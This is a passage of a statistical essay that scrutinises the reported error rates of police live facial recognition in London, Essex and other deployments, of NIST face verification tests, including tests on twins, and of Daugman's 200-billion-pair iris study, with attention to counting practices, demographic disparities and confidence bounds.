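Live facial recognition compares the faces in a live video with a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find. The software converts each face into a set of numbers, compares these with the numbers for every photograph on the list, and scores the best match. If the score is above the threshold, an officer receives an alert and decides whether to approach the person. A false alert is a false positive. The 0.0003 percent rate does not include false negatives, in which a listed person walks past without triggering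 an alert.

### One false alert in 315,000 faces

The figure comes from the Metropolitan Police's first annual report on the technology, which the force summarises in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Between September 2024 and September 2025, the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and the system generated 2,077 alerts, including false alerts for ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. Deployments in the same period led to 962 arrests.

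Ten false alerts in 3,147,436 faces is a rate of 0.00032 percent, or about one in 315,000. The two-sided 95 percent interval is about 0.00015 to 0.0006 percent. If the counts are right, the force has enough data to claim a rate below 0.001 percent, which none of the image sets in the previous section was large enough to support. However, the interval assumes independent trials. Commuters pass the same camera many times, and one who resembles a wanted person may trigger an alert each time, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater.

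The same ten false alerts are 0.48 percent of the 2,077 alerts, or one in 208. That is about 1,500 times the 0.0003 percent rate, because only one face in 1,500 triggers an alert. The lower figure is a random passer-by's risk of causing a false alert, and the higher one is the chance that a given alert is false, which is what an officer who has just received one needs to know.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) objected that dividing false alerts by all faces scanned makes the system look much more accurate than it is. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, for example, the system scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. Only 0.08 percent of the faces triggered a false alert, but seven of the eight alerts were wrong. The system has since improved by both measures. According to South West Londoner, a local news site, false alerts fell from 87.5 percent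 of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025.

A true alert means only that the system recognised someone on the list. Fewer than half of the 2,077 alerts can have led to an arrest, partly because the list includes people whom officers only check, such as sex offenders under court-imposed conditions. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) reports that in 2025 the police made 1,130 arrests and stopped another 925 people after an alert but took no further action. Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the technology. The force reports about a dozen false alerts for the year, so nearly all of the 925 must have been stopped after alerts that count as correct in the error rate.

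### Who counts the faces and who judges the alerts

The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), the national guidance for England and Wales, defines the false alert rate as the number of people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert, divided by the number of people who pass through the zone the cameras cover. It recommends a maximum of 0.1 percent in most situations, about 300 times the rate the Metropolitan Police reports.

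*MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's table of deployments, gives the number of faces seen at each one only as an estimate. Of the 21 estimates for January 2026, 16 are exact multiples of 15, whereas chance would produce only one or two. Someone probably counted a sample and multiplied. Four of the five exceptions come from Croydon, where the force has permanent cameras. The table also does not specify whether a person who walks past twice counts once or twice. Even so, the estimate for 2024–25 would have to be more than three times too high for the false alert rate to reach 0.001 percent.

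The number of false alerts depends on police judgement. Under Essex Police policy (2026), an alert is false if the operator compares the two pictures and decides that they show different people. It is a confirmed false alert if an officer speaks to the person and finds that the system was wrong. True alerts have the same two categories, so if the operator mistakes a lookalike for the wanted person, and the lookalike disappears into the crowd before an officer reaches him, the police will record a true alert.

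The London table for 2026 also divides alerts into confirmed and unconfirmed. Its rows, which run to 16 October, add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 false alerts. The false alert rate is therefore 0.00037 percent, close to the previous year's. All 17 false alerts are confirmed, while 49 alerts are listed as true but unconfirmed and none as false but unconfirmed. If "unconfirmed" means what it does in Essex, the police counted every alert they could not check as true. Most of those decisions may well be right, since most alerts that officers did check were true. But the rate is sensitive to them despite the large number of faces. It would be 0.001 percent if 30 of the 49 were wrong, and 0.0014 percent if all were.

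The table also has clerical errors. It lists the rate for Uxbridge on 1 October, where there was one false alert among 12,308 faces, as 0.00008 percent instead of 0.008 percent. Someone evidently entered the fraction and added a percent sign without multiplying by 100.

### Eight of the ten were Black

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The force replied that the figure came from "a very small sample size" and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant.

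A small sample can still give a significant result if it is lopsided enough. Suppose false alerts fall on passers-by at random. If a quarter of the people scanned were Black, at least eight of the ten people wrongly flagged would be Black only about 4 times in 10,000. If half were Black, this would happen about 5 percent of the time. By this simple test, the force's reply is correct only if Black people made up nearly half of those it scanned. That is possible in some places, and Garbett finds that the force uses the cameras disproportionately in areas with more Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity residents than the London average. The number of Black people on the watchlist also matters, because a passer-by is most likely to be mistaken for someone who looks similar.

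Controlled tests show that the software can contribute to the imbalance. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the force's software, NeoFace from the Japanese company NEC, on some 400 volunteers and a list with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White faces. At thresholds of 0.58 and below, significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or White ones triggered false alerts. At 0.60, seven volunteers triggered false alerts, and Mansfield found no significant imbalance. The force has cited the study as evidence that its system is unbiased. Peter Fussey, an academic who has studied the police trials, rejects this. Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* reports that all seven were from ethnic minorities. About 42 percent of the volunteers were White, so seven people picked at random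 would include no White person only about 2 percent of the time. This figure overstates the evidence, because the grouping was chosen after the result was known. Seven people seem too few to demonstrate a bias at 0.60 and are certainly too few to rule one out.

The force typically uses a threshold of 0.64, at which Mansfield observed no false alerts. The ten false alerts from the street are therefore among the few data points on who triggers them at that setting.

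A false alert can also lead to a stop of more than five minutes. In February 2024, before the period covered by the annual report, the system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson near London Bridge. According to South West Londoner, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. He and Big Brother Watch took the force to the High Court, which ruled for the police in April 2026. The court ruled this way because the force's policy contains clear and effective safeguards, according to the Metropolitan Police statement *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. In the same statement, the head of the force commented on the ruling and cited 12 false alerts in more than three million faces during the previous year. Nothing in his comments suggests that the court examined how the police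 had counted the false alerts.

### Measuring how many wanted people the system misses

When a wanted person walks past unrecognised, the system gives no alert and the police record nothing. Field statistics therefore cannot provide a false negative rate, however many faces the cameras scan. The College of Policing explains that police can measure it only by sending known people past the cameras and counting how often the system recognises them.

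The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes such a test. The laboratory, Britain's national institute for measurement, used video from five police deployments in July and August 2022: three in Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Mansfield had used the same recordings to test NeoFace. The 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, mingled with the public and walked past the cameras 3,988 times, about ten times each.

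The laboratory ran the recordings through Apollo 4, the software Essex Police uses, with two watchlists. The first contained the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 police custody photographs of other people, so the system should have recognised every volunteer. At a threshold of 55, it did so in 89.3 percent of passes. The second list contained only the custody photographs, so all seven alerts for volunteers were false.

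Seven false alerts in 3,988 passes is about 0.17 percent, far above any rate that police forces report, but the list was about ten times as long as the longest that London uses. The laboratory reported rates for two shorter lists without testing lists of those lengths. It divided the rate by ten to get 0.017 percent, or 1 in 5,700, for a list of 18,000, and by 100 to get 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800.

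The division is arithmetically sound. If *f* is the chance that a passer-by wrongly matches one photograph, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match in a list of *N* photographs is very nearly *Nf* as long as *Nf* is small. A list one-tenth as long therefore gives one-tenth as many false alerts. In this test, *f* was about 1 in 100 million, so counting errors per comparison of two faces instead of per passer-by would reduce even the 0.17 percent rate to 0.000001 percent.

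The data behind the calculation are much weaker. Only three volunteers triggered the seven false alerts, and the group averages show that one Black woman triggered five of them. The 60 Black women who volunteered had an average false alert rate of 0.83 percent, which matches one woman triggering five alerts in ten walks. Without her, the laboratory would have counted two false alerts, and the rate for a list of 18,000 would have been about 1 in 20,000. The laboratory gives a standard error of 0.13 percentage points for the rate of 0.17 percent, so the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero.

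The scaled rate of 1 in 5,700 is an average over many possible lists, and with any particular list a few people may be at much greater risk than everyone else. Suppose that all five of her alerts matched her to the same photograph. A random tenth of the list would have a one in ten chance of including that photograph. If it did, she would trigger an alert on about half her walks, and otherwise on none.

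The recordings also show about 132,000 members of the public, who might have provided a much larger test. But the laboratory knew only the volunteers' identities. It could not tell whether an alert for anyone else was false, so it discarded those alerts.

### Threshold, crowds and weather

The laboratory's results at five thresholds show how many recognitions the system loses as false alerts become rarer. The last column gives the rate the laboratory expects for a shorter list.

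| Threshold | Listed volunteers recognised | False alerts in 3,988 passes, list of 180,000 | Expected rate, list of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alert rate. The last entry is slightly too favourable. By the rule of three, no false alerts in 3,988 passes gives an upper bound of 0.075 percent, which becomes about 1 in 13,000 when divided by ten. Neither figure allows for each volunteer having walked past about ten times.

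The police chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised Essex not to set the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, and not to set it above 55 because the system would then miss more dangerous offenders. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would have raised the recognition rate by 1.7 percentage points and the false alert rate by 0.23 points, which Taylor did not consider necessarily worthwhile. The force kept 55. False alerts were also very unequally distributed at the lower thresholds. At 45, again with the list of 180,000, the rate was 3.52 percent for Black volunteers and 0.12 percent for White volunteers.

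Mansfield's results for NeoFace are similar to those for Apollo 4. At a threshold of 0.60, NeoFace recognised 89 percent of listed volunteers, with a false alert rate of about 1 in 6,000 for a list of 10,000. Scaled to a list of 17,000, that rate would have produced nearly 900 false alerts among the three million faces scanned in London, instead of ten. The main documented difference is that London used a stricter threshold, 0.64. This must also reduce recognition, so the Metropolitan Police cannot combine the 89 percent measured at 0.60 with the 0.0003 percent measured at 0.64.

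Recognition rates also varied from day to day. Apollo 4 recognised 84 percent of volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 93 percent at Piccadilly Circus three weeks later, a difference too large to be due to chance. This may be partly because different volunteers took part. In Mansfield's study, NeoFace did worse when the street was crowded. It recognised 83 percent of the volunteers under 20, many of whom had come on the busiest day. Mansfield attributes this partly to taller people blocking the camera's view of them.

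Neither study measured the effect of rain, because all five days were bright and sunny. Essex Police lists dim light, glare, rain and mist among the conditions that affect the system. The volunteers were also easier to recognise than many wanted people, because the organisers had asked them not to look down at their phones and had taken their watchlist photographs on the same day, whereas a custody photograph may be years old.

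A second test of the Essex system produced a much lower recognition rate. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes how University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past working police vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system recognised only 50.7 percent of those on the list at the same threshold of 55. False identifications were extremely rare. Computer Weekly reports that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others.

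Nobody has explained the gap between 89 and 51 percent. The Cambridge team tested a live system in a different town, whereas the laboratory replayed recordings. Mansfield points out that live software may have to skip faces or frames to keep up with a crowd, but it is unknown whether this happened in Chelmsford. The Cambridge result came from police vans at work, so it is probably closer to what a van achieves on an ordinary day.

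The London statistics omit the number of listed people the system missed, and the two rates give very different estimates of it. Of the 2,077 alerts, 2,067 were true. The system missed about 255 listed people if it recognised 89 percent of those who passed, and about 2,000 if it recognised 51 percent. Both estimates are only illustrations, since London uses different software and a different threshold, but in either case the misses far outnumber the ten false alerts.

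Officers with a folder of photographs would presumably miss many people too. Essex Police considers the software better than humans at recognising people from a list of hundreds or a few thousand. That is plausible, but its policy gives no error rate for officers, so there is no human figure to compare with the 0.0003 percent.

### No false alerts in Essex

Essex Police paused its deployments to consider the two studies and resumed them in April 2026. In the following months it scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments without a false alert, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The system's 173 alerts led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) attributes these results to the National Physical Laboratory.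 That cannot be right, because the laboratory used recordings from 2022.

By the rule of three, no false alerts in 353,000 faces gives an upper bound of 0.00085 percent on the false alert rate, or about 1 in 118,000. This barely supports a claim of less than 0.001 percent, provided the faces are independent. But the laboratory's rate of 1 in 5,700 would produce about 62 false alerts among 353,000 faces, and chance cannot explain the difference between 62 and none.

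The threshold does not explain it either, because ID Tech Wire reports that the 22 deployments used the same setting as the laboratory, 55. The software may have changed. Essex Police reports that its supplier improved it after the Cambridge study to reduce the differences between groups. No published test shows whether the improvements also reduced false alerts.

A shorter watchlist is a more likely explanation. The prediction of 62 false alerts is for a list of 18,000 photographs. It falls to about 6 for 1,800 photographs and to fewer than 2 for 500, so a run with no false alerts would be unremarkable with a list of 500. The announcement does not give the length of the lists, and the force's policy describes them only in general terms, as "hundreds to low thousands". If the true rate for 18,000 photographs is nearer 1 in 20,000, which is the rate without the one unlucky volunteer, then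 a list of up to about 3,000 would be compatible with no false alerts at the 95 percent level.

The ethnic make-up of the crowd may have contributed to the low false alert rate. At a threshold of 55, none of the 168 White volunteers in the laboratory's test triggered a false alert. They made up 42 percent of the volunteers, while White people make up about 81 percent of the national population, according to the census figure Mansfield cites. A crowd with a higher proportion of White people should produce fewer false alerts than the volunteers did. There is no record of the ethnic make-up of the crowds in Essex.

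Counting errors could explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it. Of the 173 alerts, 30 did not lead to an intervention. Under the force's policy, an alert that the operator dismisses as a wrong match counts as false, so the operators must have either regarded all 30 as true or left some out of the count. Even if all 30 were false, the rate would be about 1 in 11,800, half the rate expected from the laboratory results. An inflated count of faces could account for the rest only if the true number was a small fraction of 353,000. The system has also produced at least one false alert in Essex, which an equality assessment by Essex Police (2026) dates to 19 October 2024, before the pause.

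The laboratory's figure and the field result can both be correct, because they come from different watchlists and crowds. A proper comparison would require the force to publish the length of each watchlist and what happened to the 30 alerts.

### When nobody on the list walks past

As with the cracked metal parts, the share of alerts that are false depends on the base rate, here the share of people in the crowd who are on the watchlist. Suppose a million people walk past a system that recognises 89 percent of listed people and gives a false alert for 0.0003 percent of everyone else. It will give about 3 false alerts. If 700 of the people are on the list, it will also give about 623 true alerts, so about 0.5 percent of its alerts will be false. If 10 are on the list, it will give about 9 true alerts, and about a quarter of its alerts will be false. If only one is, about three-quarters will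 be false on average.

In 2026, British Transport Police cameras scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate was 0.0003 percent, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, even though the system's only alert was wrong. If people on the watchlist had triggered alerts at the same rate as on London's streets, the trial would have produced about 217 correct alerts. Either very few people on the watchlist came through the stations or the system failed to recognise those who did, and the published counts don't show which.

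In a trial the same year, Western Australia's police scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect, according to *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review that cites police figures. They made 79 arrests in the first three months. The false alert rate was 0.0009 percent of faces scanned, about three times London's, and 3.8 percent of alerts were false, eight times London's share. That share was higher partly because true alerts were rarer in Western Australia, at one in about 4,500 faces compared with one in about 1,500 in London.

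The last column of the table shows how far each result supports a claimed error rate below 0.001 percent. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports that British immigration officials tried the technology in November 2025 at Holyhead, a Welsh port. They used a watchlist of up to 4,868 people and a threshold of 0.64.

| Deployment | Faces | False alerts | Observed rate | 95 percent upper bound |
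|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2024–25 | 3,147,436 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.0005% |
| London, 2026 to 16 October | about 4,650,000 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.0005% |
| Essex, 2026 | 353,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0008% |
| London stations, 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0014% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 905,000 | 8 | 0.0009% | 0.0016% |
| Holyhead, 2025 | 7,500 | 0 | 0 | 0.04% |

The bounds assume that each face is an independent trial, and they rely on each force's count of false alerts. On that basis, only the London and Essex data support a rate below 0.001 percent. Holyhead, like Essex, had no false alerts, but with only 7,500 faces its upper bound is about 1 in 2,500.

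## Face and iris verification: one false match in a million

In one-to-one verification, a phone or passport gate compares a new image of the person in front of it with the stored image of the person he claims to be. Police cameras on the street instead compare each passing face with a whole watchlist. Apple gives a false match rate of about one in a million for unlocking its phones, and NIST, the US standards institute, uses the same rate in some of its tests of face algorithms. One in a million is 0.0001 percent, a tenth of 0.001 percent. In NIST's tests, however, the tester sets this rate before measuring anything else.

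### How NIST arrives at one in a million

NIST starts with photographs of people whose identities it knows. Each algorithm computes a similarity score for pairs of these photographs. For each algorithm, NIST finds the threshold score that one in a million pairs of different people reach. It then ranks the algorithms by their false non-match rates, the share of same-person pairs that score below that threshold.

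A NIST report card (2026) lists roughly 10 billion different-person pairs for visa photographs and 100 million for police mugshots. At a false match rate of one in a million, about 10,000 visa pairs score above the threshold, far more than the rule of 30 requires.

Every algorithm in such a ranking has the same false match rate, including the bad ones. NIST could find a one-in-a-million threshold even for an algorithm that scored faces at random, but that algorithm would accept genuine users and strangers at the same rate of one in a million.

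The face algorithm that the company Iris ID submitted to NIST in 2026 is a more realistic example. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, at a false match rate of one in a million, the algorithm rejected 1.08 percent of same-person photo pairs taken at border crossings. This put it 112th among more than 350 algorithms. A border post that used it for 100,000 honest travellers would turn away about 1,080 of them, if its photographs were like those in the test.

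The best algorithms do much better. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a vendor's summary of NIST's table as of 19 October 2026, gives the following rates. The table lists one algorithm for each of 451 developers, though not every algorithm has a result in every row.

| Photographs compared | False match rate set by NIST | Lowest false non-match rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
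| The same, with the head turned at least 45° further in one | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Border photo and self-service kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Even the lowest rejection rate, 0.14 percent, is about 1 in 700 genuine pairs, or 140 times 0.001 percent, so no algorithm in the table has both error rates below 0.001 percent. The last three rows use a false match rate of exactly 0.001 percent. At that setting, the best algorithm rejects about 1 in 30 genuine pairs with kiosk photographs, in which many people look down and some faces are partly outside the frame.

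Children are harder still to recognise years later. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk about NIST's results, includes a search of 1.6 million faces using an algorithm from Clearview AI. Among children first photographed in their early teens, the algorithm missed 15.5 percent of the girls and 22.3 percent of the boys when the second picture was taken ten years later. Searching is a different task from verification, but the same changes in appearance make both harder.

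Label errors distort both rates. If a collection contains photographs of two people under one name, an algorithm that correctly tells them apart is scored as making a false non-match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that false non-match rates fell substantially when the institute switched to a mugshot collection with more reliable names. The opposite mistake, one person under two names, produces apparent false matches, which can also raise the measured false non-match rate. At a setting of one in a million, only 10,000 of 10 billion pairs labelled as different people may score above the threshold. If 10,000 of those pairs really show the same person, they use up the whole allowance, and the threshold has to rise above the scores of many genuine pairs. An accurate algorithm would then seem to reject far more people than it would at the correct threshold.

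### The same threshold for different people

A false match rate is an average over the pairs in the test, and some pairs are much more alike than others. Almost any algorithm can tell a young man from an old woman. NIST leaves out pairs of different sex when it sets the thresholds for its ranking, and its guidance recommends comparing people of similar age, sex and ethnicity.

Grother uses an algorithm from the company Innovatrics to show how much the choice matters. At the threshold used, its overall false match rate was about 1 in 33,000. NIST also measured the rate for pairs of men aged 20 to 35, using country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. The rate was 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland, 1 in 2,600 for two from Mexico, 1 in 1,600 for two from Vietnam, and 1 in 1,550 for two from Ghana. For a man from Poland and a man from Ghana, it was one in a million or less.

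The tester can therefore get very different rates from the same algorithm and threshold. If every pair were one Polish and one Ghanaian man, this algorithm would seem to have a false match rate of one in a million. If a tenth of the pairs were two Ghanaian men instead, the average would be about 1 in 15,000. A man who wants to travel on a stolen passport will presumably choose one whose owner looks like him, so the rates for men from the same country are more relevant to a border gate than the overall rate.

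According to NIST's report card, false match rates are also commonly higher for women than for men, and tend to be higher for the youngest and oldest people. In Grother's chart for another algorithm, also at an overall rate of about 1 in 33,000, the highest rate was about 1 in 150, for comparisons between two women over 65 born in the same country. These differences are not limited to these two algorithms. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page lists a December 2019 report that measured them for nearly 200 algorithms, though their size varies considerably from one algorithm to another.

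Image quality also affects the false match rate. Grother reports that turning the head raises both the false non-match rate and the false match rate at a fixed threshold, and that comparing tiny images can give high scores to pairs of strangers. A threshold chosen on good visa photographs may therefore not give the same false match rate on poor ones.

### Twins

The largest differences are between strangers and twins. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested the algorithms submitted to NIST on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. Most of the images came from West Virginia University, which photographed volunteers at Twins Days festivals from 2010 to 2018. The other 2,478 images, of 152 same-sex pairs, came from US immigration records. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people of the same sex would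 match.

The table gives the false match rates on the festival images for five algorithms that were among the most accurate on mugshots.

| Pairs compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex | 0.01% (set by NIST) |
| Fraternal twins of different sex | 2.9% to 16.2% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3% to 84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

The few identical twins the algorithms told apart looked different in the photographs, for example because they wore hats. Newer and more accurate algorithms were no better at separating same-sex twins. A few algorithms had low false match rates for identical twins, but they also failed to match two photographs of the same twin, so they were inaccurate. Identical twins score nearly as high as two images of one person. Hanaoka and colleagues write that a threshold strict enough to exclude twins would reject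 too many genuine users to be practical.

The results for identical twins are more reliable than those for fraternal twins. Identical twins made up 90.5 percent of the festival images, and fraternal twins of different sex only 2.8 percent, or about 97 images. About 85 percent of the participants were white. NIST also discarded many images with contradictory records, such as those listing A as B's twin but B as C's. But mislabelling could not plausibly explain the difference between a rate of 99.5 percent and one in a million.

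Twins hardly affect a false match rate measured on random pairs, although Grother puts identical twins at 0.7 percent of the US population and fraternal twins at 2.4 percent. In a country of 340 million people, 0.7 percent makes about 1.2 million pairs of identical twins, among some 58 million billion possible pairs of people. A tester who drew pairs at random would find identical twins about once in 50 billion draws. An algorithm that accepted every pair of identical twins could therefore still have an average false match rate of one in a million, even though each twin's chance of being accepted as the other would be close to 100 percent.

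### Unlocking a phone

Apple qualifies its figure for Face ID, its face-unlocking system, in ways that fit these results. Grother quotes the company's warning that a false match is more likely for twins and siblings who look like the owner and for children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. The probability is higher still for these groups if the owner uses Face ID with a mask.

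These exceptions matter more for a phone than for a border gate, because the people most likely to pick up a phone live with its owner. Fraternal twins share about half their genes, as other siblings do, so the rate of about 80 percent for same-sex fraternal twins gives some idea of the risk from a brother or sister. That rate is probably too high for siblings of different ages, and NIST's threshold of 1 in 10,000 was less strict than Apple's. Face ID's rate for twins may also be different because it measures the depth of the face as well, while the algorithms NIST tested compare only ordinary photographs.

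Apple's list of exceptions does not include sex, old age or origin. The Innovatrics algorithm's false match rate for pairs of young Ghanaian men was about 21 times its overall rate. If Face ID had the same disparity, an overall rate of one in a million would mean about 1 in 47,000 for such pairs. There is no evidence that it does, but a single figure for all owners would hide such a difference if it existed.

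Testing a claim of one false match in a million takes about 3 million independent comparisons between strangers without a false match. Published false match rates for iris recognition are much lower and are based on billions of comparisons.

### Daugman's 200 billion comparisons

The iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, has a fine irregular texture that near-infrared light reveals even in dark brown eyes. John Daugman's algorithms, which most iris systems used in the 2000s, convert this texture into 2,048 bits. To compare two irises, the program calculates the Hamming distance, which is the share of bits that differ, leaving out areas hidden by eyelids, eyelashes or reflections. This distance is usually small for two images of the same eye and close to 0.5 for two different eyes, because unrelated bits agree about half the time. The program declares a match if the distance is below the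 threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

The United Arab Emirates gave Daugman the iris codes of people it had barred from entering. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005), Daugman compared all 632,500 irises with one another. They came from about 316,250 people of 152 nationalities, with each eye counted separately. The number of pairs is 632,500 × 632,499 / 2, or 200,027,808,750. Because a person's head may be tilted, the program compared each pair at seven rotations and kept the smallest distance.

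The table gives a selection of his results. The middle column is the rate converted back into a number of pairs.

| Threshold | Pairs that matched | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.317 | about 200,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.297 | about 11,000 | 1 in 18 million |
| 0.282 | about 700 | 1 in 284 million |
| 0.277 | about 74 | 1 in 2.7 billion |
| 0.272 | about 15 | 1 in 13 billion |
| 0.267 | about 4 | 1 in 50 billion |
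| 0.262 | about 1 | 1 in 200 billion |
| 0.250 | 0 | 1 in 2 trillion, calculated |
| 0.220 | 0 | 1 in 5,000 trillion, calculated |

The lowest observed rate, 1 in 200 billion, is based on a single falsely matched pair of irises. If all the pairs were independent, one match would give an upper bound on the true rate of about 1 in 42 billion. Daugman's summary states that with reasonable thresholds the false match rate is less than 1 in 200 billion. Counting matches in this test cannot establish that, because even zero matches in 200 billion independent trials would give an upper bound of 1 in 67 billion.

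### Pairs that share an iris

The pairs are not independent, because each iris appears in 632,499 of them. If one person had an unusually plain iris that resembled many others, all of its comparisons would be more likely to give a false match. The design effect for groups of trials has an equivalent for pairs. If *n* irises form *N* pairs, and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two comparisons that share an iris, the effective number of independent pairs is

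*N* / (1 + 2(*n* − 2)*r*)

The factor 2(*n* − 2) is the number of other pairs that share an iris with a given pair. For Daugman's data it is about 1.26 million, so even a tiny correlation matters. The 200 billion pairs are equivalent to about 88 billion independent ones if *r* is one in a million, and to about 158 million if it is one in a thousand. The correlation cannot exceed one half, which would give an effective number of 316,250. This is also the number of pairs one can form without using any iris twice.

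With 316,250 independent pairs and no match, the upper bound on the false match rate is about 1 in 105,000, or 0.00095 percent. On this most cautious count, the largest iris comparison of its time only just supports a claim of less than 0.001 percent. Also counting each person's two eyes as a single trial would double the bound, and the data would no longer support the claim.

This count is almost certainly too cautious. It allows for a kind of iris that matches every other iris but is so rare that none of the 632,500 was of that kind. By the rule of three, such an iris could occur up to once in about 211,000, but nobody has a physical reason to expect one. An iris that matched just one in a thousand others would have produced about 632 matches in Daugman's data, and he found none at thresholds below 0.26. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that false matches are extremely rare among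 irises like those in the database. They are weaker evidence about unusual irises, because that evidence depends on the number of irises sampled (632,500), not the number of pairs compared (200 billion).

The same problem affects face tests, probably more severely, because some faces look more ordinary than others and people in the same family or ethnic group tend to look alike. One volunteer caused five of the seven false alerts in the police test described above.

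### Rates that nobody has observed

The last two rows of the iris table come from a formula. Daugman treats the comparison of two unrelated irises as a series of coin tosses, in which heads means that two bits differ. The number of heads in *N* independent tosses follows a binomial distribution, so that the chance of exactly *m* heads is

*N*! / (*m*! (*N* − *m*)!) × *p*^*m* (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *m*)

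where *p*, the chance of heads, was 0.499 in his data. *N* is smaller than 2,048 because neighbouring parts of an iris resemble each other. With 2,048 independent tosses, the distances would have a standard deviation of about 0.011, but the observed one was 0.034. *Iris Recognition* (2020) gives Daugman's later estimate of *N* for the 200 billion comparisons as 244.

The false match rate *F* for one rotation is the sum of the chances of all distances below the threshold. With seven rotations, a pair of strangers has seven chances to match, and the rate becomes 1 − (1 − *F*)^7. This curve fits the observed scores very closely. Daugman then extends the curve beyond the smallest observed distance, about 0.26, down to 0.22, where it gives a false match rate of 1 in 5,000 trillion, 25,000 times rarer than anything in the data.

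The step assumes that the distribution keeps its binomial shape in the tail, where no observations can test it. A good fit to billions of ordinary pairs near the middle does not guarantee this, because the most extreme similarities may have different causes. For example, two images might resemble each other because the program has mistaken an eyelid for part of the iris in both, whereas the formula covers only chance agreement between correctly recorded irises. The step also assumes that the curve is the same for everyone. *Searching for doppelgängers*, a later paper that uses the same database, explains that a universal curve is attractive because a threshold then translates directly into a probability, whoever the two people are.

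Tests elsewhere partly support the extrapolation. Daugman, in *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes*, cites a US government test with 1.7 billion comparisons in which the smallest distance was about 0.28, in line with his table. In an interview with Identity Week, he cites a NIST test with 1.2 trillion comparisons and a false match rate of 1 in 40 billion at a threshold of 0.28. That rate corresponds to 30 false matches, so it was measured rather than extrapolated. It is at least 15 times lower than the rate in the Emirates at nearly the same threshold. The difference favours iris recognition, but it means a rate calculated from one collection may be wrong by a large factor for another. The factor could be larger, in either direction, in the unobserved part of the curve.

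Daugman needed such small rates because he was considering a national identity card for Britain. To check whether any of 60 million people had registered twice, the authorities would have to compare about 1,800 trillion pairs. At his calculated rate for a threshold of 0.22, they should expect 0.36 false matches if they used one eye per person, or about a 30 percent chance of at least one. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, they would get about 36, which officials could still check by hand. An error that large in the extrapolation would not have ruined the scheme, but it would matter much more if the authorities treated every match as proof of fraud.

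Daugman's *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* (University of Cambridge) reports that lowering the threshold by 0.01 makes false matches nearly ten times rarer. The title is misleading, because under Daugman's own formula the probability of a false match grows almost in proportion to the size of the database. A slightly stricter threshold can compensate, but it causes more false non-matches.

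The false non-match rate depends on the camera. Daugman expected it to be below 1 percent at a threshold of 0.22 with good cameras and cooperative people. In an earlier data set from a poorer camera, distances between images of the same eye averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.065. If those distances were roughly normally distributed, about 4.5 percent would exceed 0.22. Even 1 percent is a thousand times 0.001 percent, so in iris recognition, as in face recognition, only one of the two error rates is extremely low.

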